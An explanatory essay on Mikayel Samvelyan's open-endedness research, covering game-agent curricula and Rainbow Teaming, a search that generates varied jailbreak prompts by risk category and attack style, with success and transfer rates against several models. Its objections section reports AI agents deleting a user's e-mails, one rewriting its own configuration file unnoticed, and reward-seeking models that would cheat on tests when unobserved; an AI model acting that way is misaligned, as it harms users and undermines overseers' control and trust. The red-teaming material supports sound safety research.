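# Mikayel Samvelyan's Rainbow Teaming and his research on open-ended AI

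## Samvelyan's career and his argument for open-ended training

Mikayel Samvelyan is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. He studies open-endedness, the property of a system that keeps producing new challenges from which a learner can still learn. In 2024 he co-led Rainbow Teaming, a method that automatically searches for a varied set of prompts that make a language model answer unsafely, so that its developers can train it to refuse them. This is a kind of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Rainbow Teaming grew out of his research on agents that play video games. Both are based on the argument that training should keep exposing an AI system to things it has not seen, because this makes the system robust. A robust system behaves acceptably even with situations, inputs or other agents that it did not encounter in training.

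### Career

Samvelyan earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in informatics and applied mathematics at Yerevan State University in Armenia, then an MSc in computer science at Oxford under Shimon Whiteson. With Whiteson's group he co-wrote QMIX (2018), a method for training teams of agents, and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC (2019), a benchmark for such teams. Before joining Meta, he also held research and engineering jobs at Reddit, Toptal, Mentor and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. He did his PhD at University College London under Tim Rocktäschel while working as a research assistant at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. His thesis is dated October 2024 and was released as a preprint in December 2025. Its main chapters cover MiniHack (a toolkit for building game worlds), MAESTRO (a way of training agents for two-player games), MADRID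 (a search for weaknesses in football-playing agents) and Rainbow Teaming.

In the winter of 2025–26, Samvelyan described himself on his homepage as a Senior Research Scientist on Google DeepMind's Open-Endedness team. His former supervisor, Tim Rocktäschel, leads that team, according to Rocktäschel's TWIML AI profile.

### Policies and regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses its actions) to collect more reward over time. The environments in Samvelyan's work usually have a huge number of variants, called levels, which differ in details such as where the walls stand or how a racetrack bends. A person or an algorithm has to choose which levels the agent practises on. The levels with the lowest scores aren't always a good choice, because some levels are impossible and no agent can learn anything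 from them.

Regret gets around this. It is the gap between the best achievable result on a task and the result the agent gets. For a level θ and a policy π, Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, writes it as

regret(θ, π) = V<sub>θ</sub>(π\*) − V<sub>θ</sub>(π)

where V<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward on that level and π\* is the best policy for it. If the best achievable score is 10 and the agent gets 3, regret is 7. On an impossible level the best policy and the agent both get 0, so regret is 0 and the level drops out of consideration.

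A training program can use this number to build a curriculum, the order in which a learner meets its training tasks. A part of the program called the teacher looks for levels with high regret, and the student trains on them. As the student's regret on those levels falls, the teacher has to look for others. A theorem shows that if teacher and student reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the student's policy minimizes its worst-case regret. This robustness guarantee depends on reaching equilibrium, which an actual training run may not do. Because π\* is also unknown in practice, programs estimate regret, for instance by comparing the highest score the agent has ever reached on a level with the score it now expects there. Samvelyan concedes that a bad estimate can lead the teacher to choose levels where the agent merely had bad luck.

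He applies the idea to language models by noting that every prompt, however hostile, has some safe answer, even if it is only a refusal. The best achievable result is therefore always a safe answer, and the gap between that and the model's actual answer can serve as regret. The analogy holds, but a model that refused every request would have zero regret by this measure, so anyone who trains on it has to measure helpfulness separately.

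### Quality-diversity search and MAP-Elites

A search that only maximises regret may find the same failure repeatedly. A developer who wants to repair a system needs to find many different failures. Quality-diversity search serves this purpose by looking for many good solutions that differ in chosen features.

The method needs two functions. The fitness function *f* gives each solution *x* a number *f*(*x*) that measures how well it serves the purpose of the search. The descriptor function *d* maps the same solution to a point *d*(*x*) in a space of features. For every point *z* in that space, the search looks for the solution with *d*(*x*) = *z* and the highest possible *f*(*x*).

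MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity algorithm that Samvelyan uses, cuts the feature space into a grid, the archive, and keeps the best solution found so far in each cell. It starts with a handful of random solutions and then repeats four steps:

1. Sample a solution *x* at random from the archive.
2. Mutate it, that is, change it a little, to get a new solution *x*′.
3. Evaluate the newcomer by computing *f*(*x*′) and *d*(*x*′).
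4. Place it in the cell that *d*(*x*′) names if that cell is empty or holds a solution of lower fitness. Otherwise throw it away.

Take a toy archive of prompts with two features, length and form, and hence four cells.

| Cell | Fitness before | Newcomer | Fitness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Long question | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Short role-play | empty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
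| Long role-play | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |

Suppose the program samples the long question and shortens it. The result has fitness 0.6, so it replaces the existing short question, which has 0.4. Then the program turns the long question into a short role-play with fitness 0.3. The role-play is the weakest prompt in the archive, but it stays because its cell was empty. If the program then produces a new long question with fitness 0.65, it discards it because the long question already in the archive is the one prompt it doesn't beat.

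An ordinary optimiser would have kept only the 0.7. The 0.3 is worth keeping because a later mutation of it may be very strong, making a poor solution a stepping stone to a good one. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give an example from POET, a system that evolves terrains and trains agents to cross them. By moving agents from one terrain to another, POET produced agents that could handle terrains on which direct training failed.

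### The argument of the thesis

Samvelyan starts with how developers usually train AI. They design a task or collect a dataset, train a model on it until its performance levels off, and then stop. An image classifier that has learned its dataset has nothing more to learn from it. The same is true of an agent that has mastered an Atari game, or a team of agents that has mastered SMAC, his own benchmark. He calls this a "learning wall". A model that has reached it is likely to fail in situations its designers did not think of.

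Designers of training environments cannot anticipate everything, because the world is too varied and is full of other agents. These agents are especially hard to plan for because, unlike the walls of a maze, they change their behaviour in response to the agent being trained. An agent that copes with every maze may still do badly with an unfamiliar co-player (an opponent or teammate in the same game).

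Samvelyan concludes from this that challenges and solutions should develop together. A process should generate new tasks as the learner improves, each hard for the learner at its current level, so that the learner keeps improving.

Hughes and colleagues, whose account of open-endedness Samvelyan cites, make the idea precise. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another (policies, levels, proofs) and tries to predict what comes next. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at time *t*, some later item is always harder to predict than any given one:

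for every *T* > *t* there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

It is learnable if watching for longer always helps:

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

An open-ended system produces output that an observer finds both novel and learnable. A television that shows random static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned what static looks like, nothing new appears. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels shows plenty that is new, but it isn't open-ended either, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

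Existing systems meet this demanding standard only for a while. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, prioritizing those it could learn the most from. Its novelty began to level off after about a month. MAP-Elites with a fixed grid has the same limit, because eventually every cell holds roughly the best solution it can. So when Samvelyan calls his methods open-ended, he is describing what they aim for, not what they have achieved. His argument also doesn't rule out a simpler alternative, which is to train on a huge random assortment of levels instead of developing the tasks and the learner together. Only experiments such as those with MAESTRO can settle whether a curriculum that adapts to the learner does better.

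In the last chapter of his thesis, Samvelyan looks beyond games and red-teaming. He argues that models should generate their own problems, solve them and train on the results, because developers are running short of human-written text and expert labels are slow and expensive to collect. He gives three reasons to think this is feasible. First, language models are good at producing variations on an example, so they can serve as mutation operators in a search like MAP-Elites. Second, they have learned from human writing roughly what people find interesting, which keeps the search away from pointless novelty. Third, they will keep improving. He presents Rainbow Teaming as an early case, in which a search found a model's weaknesses and produced the data to fix them, but acknowledges that he and his colleagues completed only one such round.

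In the near term, he expects progress in areas where the environment gives feedback, such as programming, where code either runs or does not. Later, he hopes agents will form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results, with groups of models debating or judging one another's work as juries. He ends the chapter by describing such self-directed breakthroughs as "potentially paving the way to artificial superhuman intelligence". He has since taken a step in this direction with SPARQ (2025), a paper on generating reasoning problems by quality-diversity search, whose co-authors include Edward Hughes.

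### Objections and replies

One of Samvelyan's premises is out of date. In 2024 he noted that models could not yet make significant scientific discoveries and took this as a sign of the wall, but they now make such discoveries. Jack Clark reports in his newsletter that the start-up Physical Superintelligence, whose research system ran a non-public Anthropic model, proved a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The conjecture had been open since 2008.

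The diagnosis could still be right without this premise. Hughes and colleagues thought that a language model might get beyond its training data if an external test separated its valid attempts from its invalid ones, and mathematics offers an unusually clear test. The new proofs may therefore come from roughly the kind of loop Samvelyan was asking for. They may instead come mostly from more training of a fairly conventional kind, in which case the limit of such training was further off than he believed and open-endedness is less necessary. The proofs alone do not show which explanation is correct.

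The other objections concern danger. Hughes and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about open-ended systems, call them "increasingly unpredictable by design" and note that they often lack a well-defined objective that a designer could adjust. They add that people can only steer a system whose products they at least partly understand. Their definition strengthens this last point, because once people can't understand a system's products, the system is no longer learnable for them and so no longer open-ended for them either. They want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, and say that a system with these problems is not worth building.

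Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue this point more strongly. Their central claim is that a safety check does not stay valid. An overseer may correctly judge that the risk from a system's next products is below some threshold, while the risk from later, stranger products is above it. They also expect failures to be hard to trace, since small early differences grow, and they see a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety. They cite OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent, as a warning. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's e-mails after the software that compresses its working memory dropped the instruction to ask first. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's own configuration file, and nobody noticed the drift in its behaviour for two weeks.

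These objections count only partly against Samvelyan. The e-mail case is a memory fault that could affect any agent working for long stretches, and it has little to do with a search for novelty. The configuration file is more relevant, because the system altered what was meant to guide it. The formal argument relies on an observer who stops learning at time *t*, but the other half of the definition says that an observer who keeps watching keeps improving. The argument is therefore a good one against certifying an open-ended system once and then leaving it alone, but a much weaker one against continuous oversight, which Sheth and colleagues themselves recommend. They also grant that misalignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

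A newer worry from the theory of reinforcement learning concerns variety itself, which is central to his prescription. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A model reward-hacks when it gets high reward by means its designers did not intend. It reward-seeks when it reasons about what will earn reward and acts on the answer, which may for now be exactly what the designers wanted. *Physics of RL*, a blog post built around a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The intuition is that a trick specific to one environment earns reward only there, while the habit of working out what the grader wants earns reward in every environment. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training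 is diverse enough.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for why traits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces the framework, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

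If the hypothesis about diverse training is right, Samvelyan's training approach has a side effect that his measure of robustness would not detect. Meinke describes a model that could cheat on a programming task by hard-coding the answers to the tests, but refrains because it predicts that a grader would probably catch it. This model is robust in Samvelyan's sense because it behaves acceptably in one new situation after another, but it would stop doing so once it concluded that nobody was checking.

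The evidence so far is thin. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that the effect depends on a model carrying over what it learns about reward in one environment to others. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment on the model o3. They took versions from successive stages of its reinforcement learning and trained each on synthetic documents saying that its grader preferred one thing and its users or some other authority preferred another. The later versions followed the grader's preferences more. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the procedure on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both experiments compare less training with more, but the hypothesis is about narrow versus varied training, which neither tested.

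Samvelyan's side has a decent reply to most of this. Each of his methods maximises an explicit quantity, regret or fitness, that a designer can inspect and change. Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts, and the model under attack stays the same until people decide to retrain it. That retraining used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so it did not train the model to maximise a reward. Narrow training is hardly safe either, since it leaves a model's behaviour untested in most of the situations it will meet. Even Sheth and colleagues, citing Rainbow Teaming, propose using open-ended search for red-teaming, and they also propose having overseers evolve alongside the systems they watch. Control is also an active research topic among Samvelyan's colleagues. MATS's *Michael Dennis*, a profile of the DeepMind researcher who contributed the theory behind MAESTRO, lists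 "safe and controllable open-ended systems" as his current interest.

The reply works well for red-teaming but much less well for the self-improving systems in the thesis's last chapter, where the model does change each round, with minimal human intervention. Samvelyan does not discuss in that chapter how people would keep such a system under control. He mostly uses "safety" to mean robustness, as in a car that copes with an unfamiliar road or a chatbot that a hostile user cannot talk into giving dangerous advice. A model that resists every such user could still have learned the wrong aims in training, and there is no particular reason to expect a search for prompts that draw unsafe answers to reveal this.

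## Experiments with game-playing agents

Between 2018 and 2024, Samvelyan co-wrote several papers on game-playing agents. Only MAESTRO directly tests whether a curriculum that adapts to the learner makes agents more robust. The others provide benchmarks and a method for finding agents' weaknesses, and one of the benchmarks turned out to be much easier than it looked.

### SMAC and SMACv2

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight. AI programs had mostly played it as people do, with one controller giving orders to every unit. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC), Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) kept only the battles and gave every unit its own agent. Each agent can see up to 9 of the game's distance units away and shoot up to 6. It cannot tell whether a teammate outside its sight is far away or dead. The enemy army follows the game's built-in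 script. SMAC consists of 14 battles, and a team's score is the percentage it wins.

A team cannot win these battles unless its members coordinate. Killing enemies one at a time usually helps, but if every agent fires at an enemy that is nearly dead, the team wastes most of its shots. Each agent's best target therefore depends on what the others are shooting at. In a battle called "corridor", six units face 24 and must block a narrow passage together to avoid being surrounded. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a simple script in which the whole team attacks the nearest enemy until it dies. Although the limits on sight did not apply to this script, it won no games in nine of the 14 battles.

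*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) presents a training method that estimates the value of each action for each agent and combines these estimates into a team value that never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can then choose the action with the highest value for itself, and together these choices give the highest value for the team. However, QMIX cannot exactly represent cases where an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment.

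QMIX was the best method on SMAC overall in 2019, as these win rates from four of the battles suggest. The figures for the two learning methods are medians over five training runs.

| Battle | Agents that learn independently | QMIX | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units against the same 8 | 10% | 97% | 42% |
| 24 units against the same 24 | 99% | 85% | 43% |
| 27 units against 30 | 0% | 49% | 0% |
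| "Corridor", 6 units against 24 | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Within a few years, newer algorithms were winning nearly every game on most of the maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022) suspected that these wins overstated the algorithms' ability. Every SMAC battle starts with the same units in the same places, and little that happens afterwards is random, so a team might win by memorising a sequence of moves and replaying it.

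To find out, they trained agents whose only inputs were the time step and their own identity number. With MAPPO, another leading training method, these nearly blind agents did as well on four of the maps as agents that could see the game. On several others they did worse but still won often. Nearly blind teams learned a good policy with MAPPO, QMIX or both on all but four maps.

The agents also received a list of available actions, which partly revealed where the enemies were because an agent can attack only an enemy within range. A second test, however, supports the same conclusion. Ellis and colleagues hid all observations from a network and trained it to predict the values that a fully trained QMIX team assigned to its situation. For most of a battle, the network's error was only 5–10% of the average value.

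SMACv2 removes the fixed starts. It draws the units for each battle at random, with two common types at 45% each and a special type at 10%. It also randomises the starting positions, either mirroring the two armies across the map or surrounding the learned team with enemies. A smaller change gives each unit type its true sight and attack range, except that close-combat units get a slightly longer reach.

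The nearly blind agents failed on every SMACv2 map. QMIX and MAPPO had roughly even win rates when the armies were equal, and very low ones when 20 units faced 23. Much of the difficulty came from the random positions. When Ellis and colleagues fixed the positions again in the five-unit battles, MAPPO's win rate returned to nearly 100%.

They also built a version that makes sharing information necessary. In its hardest setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it, and the others have to infer what to attack from that agent's behavior. Both methods struggled to reach even modest win rates, though they nearly solved some of the same battles when all the agents could see the enemies.

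A high score on the original SMAC is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and on several maps it is hardly evidence that the agents use what they observe. SMACv2 is a better test but still limited, because it draws training and test battles from the same distribution, the enemy always follows the same script, and the teammates have always trained together. An agent that does well on it can handle new arrangements of familiar elements, but its performance with an unfamiliar co-player, the case that worries Samvelyan most, remains unknown.

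### MiniHack

NetHack is an old and difficult computer game in which the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 randomly generated levels. In 2021, reinforcement learning agents could not master the full game, and it combines so many difficulties that researchers could not easily tell why an agent had failed. In *MiniHack the Planet*, Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021) introduced a toolkit for building small worlds from NetHack's parts, which include more than 580 kinds of monster and 450 kinds of item. They wanted to keep the game's variety while letting researchers add one difficulty at a time.

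The researcher writes a short description of a level in a language that NetHack's developers created, or produces one with a few lines of Python. One example is about ten lines long. It tells the program to:

- choose lava, water or ice at random;
- draw two rivers of it across a 10-by-10 grid;
- put two random monsters in random places;
- turn 5% of the floor into trees;
- place a staircase somewhere.

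Because the description leaves much to chance, the program produces a different level each time it runs. The researcher can make the task harder by adding a line, such as one that places another monster. Samvelyan and colleagues also supplied ready-made tasks, including 44 in which the agent has to find its way to a goal. Others require it to use objects. In one, the agent must find a wand of death in a maze and zap a Minotaur with it before it can safely eat an apple.

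Samvelyan and his colleagues tested a standard learning algorithm called IMPALA on all the tasks. On the navigation tasks, they also tested two methods that reward an agent for exploring. They ran each experiment five times. The agents learned many simple tasks quickly but failed when the tasks became harder. All three methods solved a small version of a task in which the agent must find a key and open a door, but none solved the large version. Agents learned to zap a wand at a monster, but made no progress when they had to complete a longer sequence of steps first. On the hardest version of a river-crossing task, with moving monsters and deadly lava, they earned no reward. These agents were small networks that learned from scratch, so the results are weak evidence of what current AI systems could do in the same environments.

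These results are also limited evidence about robustness, despite the endless supply of levels. The agents trained and were tested on the full range of levels for each task, and they mostly failed because they could not learn the task. Researchers cannot measure how well an agent's skills transfer if it never finds the reward.

One smaller experiment does concern transfer. It used PAIRED, a method that trains three networks together: an adversary that designs levels and two agents that play them. The adversary is rewarded more the further the second agent outscores the first, because this gap estimates the first agent's regret. The adversary could place only a wall, lava, a monster and a locked door in a 5-by-5 room. Even so, as training went on, the first agent got better at a larger, unseen world of two rooms with monsters, locked doors and lava. IMPALA agents trained directly on that world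 had learned nothing.

This is what Samvelyan's argument predicts, because easier levels served as stepping stones to a task that was too hard to learn directly. But the paper does not present the two results as a controlled comparison, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the adversary's choices from the effect of starting in smaller rooms.

### MAESTRO

PAIRED adapts the level to the learner. Self-play, the method behind the best Go programs, adapts the opponent by having the agent play copies of itself. In *MAESTRO*, Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) argue that a teacher has to choose the level and the opponent together, because a level may be hard only against certain opponents. For example, an open field is dangerous against an opponent who charges, but a maze may be more trouble against one who hides.

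They illustrate this with a table of a student's regret against three opponents on four levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that chooses the level and the opponent separately, each by highest average regret, takes level 3 and opponent C, which together give a regret of 0.4. The highest regret in the table is 0.6, for opponent A on level 1. The teacher would not choose this pair, because level 1 ties for the lowest average among levels and A ties for the lowest among opponents.

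MAESTRO searches over pairs. It saves frozen copies of the student during training and uses them as opponents, and for each copy it keeps a separate list of the levels on which the student's estimated regret was highest. Training then goes as follows:

1. The program picks an opponent, usually the one whose list contains the level with the highest regret. Every other opponent keeps a small chance, so that the student doesn't forget how to beat it.
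2. Half the time, it takes a level from that opponent's list, and the student plays it and learns from the result.
3. The rest of the time, it generates a random new level and has the student play it without learning. If the estimated regret is high enough, the level goes on the list.

Freezing the opponents keeps the lists accurate. In ordinary self-play, the opponent changes along with the student, so a level that was hard earlier may be easy now, and old regret estimates become unreliable.

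Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on two games. In LaserTag, two agents hunt each other through a grid of walls, and each sees only the 5-by-5 area in front of it. In MultiCarRacing, two cars race around a track and can push or block each other. The student trained on randomly generated levels, and the researchers tested it on 13 human-designed LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks. They compared MAESTRO with six other methods, three that used random levels and three that used levels chosen for high regret. Within each group, the methods differed in how they chose opponents. The researchers trained ten agents per method for LaserTag and five for racing, each with a different random seed, and had every agent play against agents trained with the other methods.

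MAESTRO had the best average results in both games. In LaserTag the self-play methods led early, but MAESTRO soon overtook them. In racing it beat each of the six rivals and spent less time off the track. In a further experiment with ten seeds, it also did better than versions of itself that chose opponents at random or by how often they beat the student, so its advantage did not come only from having varied opponents.

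The way MAESTRO's levels changed during training supports the argument for choosing levels and opponents as pairs. In LaserTag, the walls grew denser throughout training. The grids grew larger at first, but once the opponents had become skilled, MAESTRO chose smaller grids, where the student met its opponent sooner and more often. Methods that chose levels without regard to the opponent shrank the grid much less.

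Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO agents with specialists, each trained on only one of four LaserTag levels or three Formula 1 tracks. Each specialist received as many updates as MAESTRO's student. The MAESTRO agents had never seen these levels or tracks, but on average they beat the specialists. The specialists had met a much narrower range of situations, and they may have lost mainly because they could not handle an unfamiliar opponent. A specialist with more training or better-chosen practice opponents might have won.

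The experiments show fairly clearly that a large random assortment of levels did not do as well in these two games. However, the games are small, with LaserTag grids measuring at most 15 by 15, and all the opponents in the tests came from the same few training methods. The results therefore don't show how large the advantage would be in a more complex environment or against people.

The guarantee on worst-case regret also holds for MAESTRO, but only in two-player zero-sum games, and again only if training reaches equilibrium. If the players can see the full state of the game, the student then plays a Nash equilibrium on every level in the teacher's mix. If some information is hidden, the result is weaker, and the student plays an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent knows the level in advance but the student does not.

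Both test games hide part of the map, so only the weaker result applies to them. Samvelyan and colleagues list as an open question the conditions under which training would provably reach equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the teacher can choose any possible opponent, but the program can choose only past versions of the student. A strategy that the student never faced in training could therefore still defeat it.

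### MADRID

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) introduces MADRID, a method for finding strategic weaknesses in a finished agent. MADRID leaves the agent unchanged and searches for positions in which it plays badly. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues tested it on TiZero, which controls a full team in Google Research Football, a video game with eleven players on each side. TiZero had trained by self-play with a curriculum that people designed, and its creators reported that it had learned to master the game.

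MADRID uses MAP-Elites. Each solution is a starting position in the football game, and its fitness is TiZero's estimated regret from that position. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and has a further dimension for reference policies, which are other football-playing programs, including saved versions of TiZero.

The reference policies are needed because nobody knows the best possible way to play football from a given position. The program therefore lets a reference policy play from that position against TiZero, lets TiZero play from the same position against a copy of itself, and compares the results:

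estimated regret(θ) = V<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>ref</sub>, π<sub>T</sub>) − V<sub>θ</sub>(π<sub>T</sub>, π<sub>T</sub>)

Here θ is the position, π<sub>T</sub> is TiZero, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy, and V is the average result for the side named first. Suppose a goal counts as 1 and, over many attempts from the same position, the reference policy scores half the time and TiZero scores a tenth of the time. The estimated regret is then 0.4. The true regret is at least that large, since the best possible policy would do at least as well as the reference.

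This estimate can reveal TiZero's mistakes even when the reference policy is not a better player overall. If a weaker program gets a better result from a position, TiZero missed a better way to play it. But when every reference policy makes the same mistake as TiZero, the gap is zero and the estimate doesn't detect the mistake.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search with three random seeds and found significant tactical shortcomings in TiZero. Samvelyan illustrates eleven kinds in his thesis. In one position, TiZero is tricked into shooting at its own goal. In another, three of its defenders fail to stop an opponent who runs slowly past them and scores. TiZero also misjudges offsides, hesitates before shooting, and shoots from poor positions when it could reach better ones. A casual human player would notice many of these errors at once, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that TiZero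 had mastered the game.

The results do not show how often TiZero would make such errors in an ordinary match. The search could place the ball wherever TiZero did worst, and some of the positions it found may hardly ever arise. A few lucky goals by the reference policy can also inflate an estimate, and the archive keeps the highest estimate in each cell. Replaying the final positions many times would correct for this. There is much less doubt that the weaknesses exist, especially where a recording shows TiZero scoring an own goal.

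MADRID became the model for Rainbow Teaming, but it used a football simulator, which has advantages that an open conversation lacks. The simulator can restore the same position repeatedly and swap one player for another while everything else stays the same. The ball's coordinates determine which cell a position belongs to. Most importantly, the simulator counts goals, so nobody has to judge whether TiZero did well. A conversation with a language model has no such score. A person or another model has to judge whether the answer is unsafe, and the search can then succeed by finding prompts that fool the judge.

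## How Rainbow Teaming finds adversarial prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses language models for most of its search. A Mutator model rewrites prompts to attack the Target model, and a Judge model compares the Target's answers. The search needs no access to the Target's internal workings, so it can also attack models that a company offers only through an online interface.

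### One round of the search

The archive for the safety experiments is a grid of 10 risk categories by 10 attack styles. The categories include fraud, self-harm and terrorism, and the styles include role-play, slang, misspellings and emotional manipulation. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt and the Target's answer to it. To start, a language model writes prompts for the risk categories from scratch, and the Mutator rewrites them in the various styles. The program then repeats five steps:

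1. Draw a stored prompt at random, and separately choose a destination cell.
2. Have the Mutator rewrite the prompt twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
3. Compare the result with the prompt it came from, and discard it if the wording is too similar.
4. Send the new prompt to the Target.
5. Have the Judge compare the Target's answer with the one stored for the destination cell. The prompt that drew the more unsafe answer keeps the cell. If the cell is empty, the new prompt simply takes it.

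If the program draws a role-play prompt about planning a crime and the destination cell is fraud with misspellings, the Mutator first changes the subject to fraud and then misspells the words. In Samvelyan and colleagues' example, the role-play remains after both rewrites, so the new prompt combines two attack styles although the archive files it under one. This probably helps the search, but it also makes the cell labels only approximate.

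The similarity check uses BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures shared wording. With a threshold of 0.6, the check discards about 24% of the rewritten prompts.

A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters is both the Mutator and the Judge. The order of two answers can affect a language model's verdict, so the program runs the Judge twice in each order and takes the majority verdict. The Judge receives the answers without the prompts, and its instructions cover harm in general, so a prompt can win a fraud cell because its answer is dangerous in some other way.

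### Changes to MAP-Elites

Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell before mutating a prompt, whereas plain MAP-Elites mutates a solution first and then works out which cell it belongs to. Choosing the cell first removes the need for an error-prone classifier to sort the prompts, and it keeps the Mutator from missing whole categories. It also lets the program focus on cells where it has not yet found a strong attack.

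To do this, it gives every cell a fitness, which is the probability that the stored answer is unsafe according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The published rule for choosing a destination cell *z* is

*p*(*z*) ∝ exp(*F*[*z*] / *t*)

where *F*[*z*] is the cell's fitness and *t* is a positive number called the temperature. Samvelyan and colleagues write that this favours cells with low fitness, but the formula does the opposite. Take two cells with fitness 0.2 and 0.9, and let *t* be 0.5. The formula gives them weights of about 1.5 and 6.0, so the program would choose the stronger cell four times as often. With a minus sign in front of *F*[*z*], the weights are about 0.67 and 0.17, and the weaker cell is four times as likely.

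The formula therefore seems to be missing a minus sign, and Samvelyan repeats it in his thesis. The sign makes a large difference because the safety experiments used a temperature of 0.1, at which the ratio between these two cells is about 1,100 to 1. A search that avoided its weak cells so strongly would probably not have filled the archive as well as this one did, so the mistake is more likely in the printed formula than in the program. But anyone who rebuilds the method from the formula will get a worse search.

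The other main change is that the Judge's comparison decides which prompt stays, instead of a fitness score. Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparison because language models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one, and because a score with a maximum can't register any improvement on a prompt that reaches it. The disadvantage is that comparisons can be inconsistent. A Judge could prefer prompt A to B, B to C and C to A, and the prompt in a cell would then keep changing without getting better.

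### What each part contributes

Samvelyan and colleagues tested the design by removing parts of it and using the reduced versions to attack Llama 2-chat 7B, a Meta chat model with 7 billion parameters. In one version, the program ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch. In another, it rewrote stored prompts but never moved them to a different cell. Both versions succeeded less often than the full method. This is good evidence, at least for this model, that the stepping stones in Samvelyan's general argument also matter in the search for prompts.

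Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Their self-BLEU, which measures how much wording they share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Because the categories overlap, the search could reuse its best prompts in several cells, and this repetition made the version without the filter worse despite its higher success rate.

In the last test, Llama Guard's score replaced the Judge, so a new prompt won its cell if Llama Guard rated the answer more likely to be unsafe. Success measured by Llama Guard went up, but success measured by GPT-4, an OpenAI model not used in the search, was lower than with the Judge. The search was exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. The archive also nearly stopped changing once the scores reached their maximum. With the Judge, it kept changing, which Samvelyan and colleagues interpret as continuing improvement,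 but the number of changes alone doesn't show this, since an inconsistent Judge would also produce changes.

### Attack results from 2024

The main experiments ran for 2,000 iterations and used two classifiers to decide which attacks had succeeded. GPT-4 counted an attack as successful if the answer was unsafe in any way, while Llama Guard counted it only if the answer was unsafe in the cell's own risk category. GPT-4 is the more independent classifier because Llama Guard's scores also helped steer the search.

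GPT-4 classified about 92% of the prompts in the final archives as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% as successful against two other open models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-chat were no more resistant than the 7B version, with attack success rates of at least 90%. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

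Samvelyan and colleagues then tested each archive on models other than the one it was made for. They sent each prompt four times and counted it as successful if Llama Guard classified any of the four answers as unsafe.

| Archive made for | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
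| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

On average, prompts were about half as successful against a new model as against the original. Prompts that worked on a resistant model usually worked on a weaker one too, but the reverse was much less common. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude from the 66% success rate on GPT-4o that open and closed models do not differ significantly. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o is only one closed model and the rate on it ranged from 12% to 66% depending on the archive.

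The Target had no system prompt, the instruction a developer places before a conversation, during these attacks. Adding one to Llama 2-chat 7B made a considerable difference.

| System prompt | Success by GPT-4 | Success by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Asks for helpful answers | 82% | 93% |
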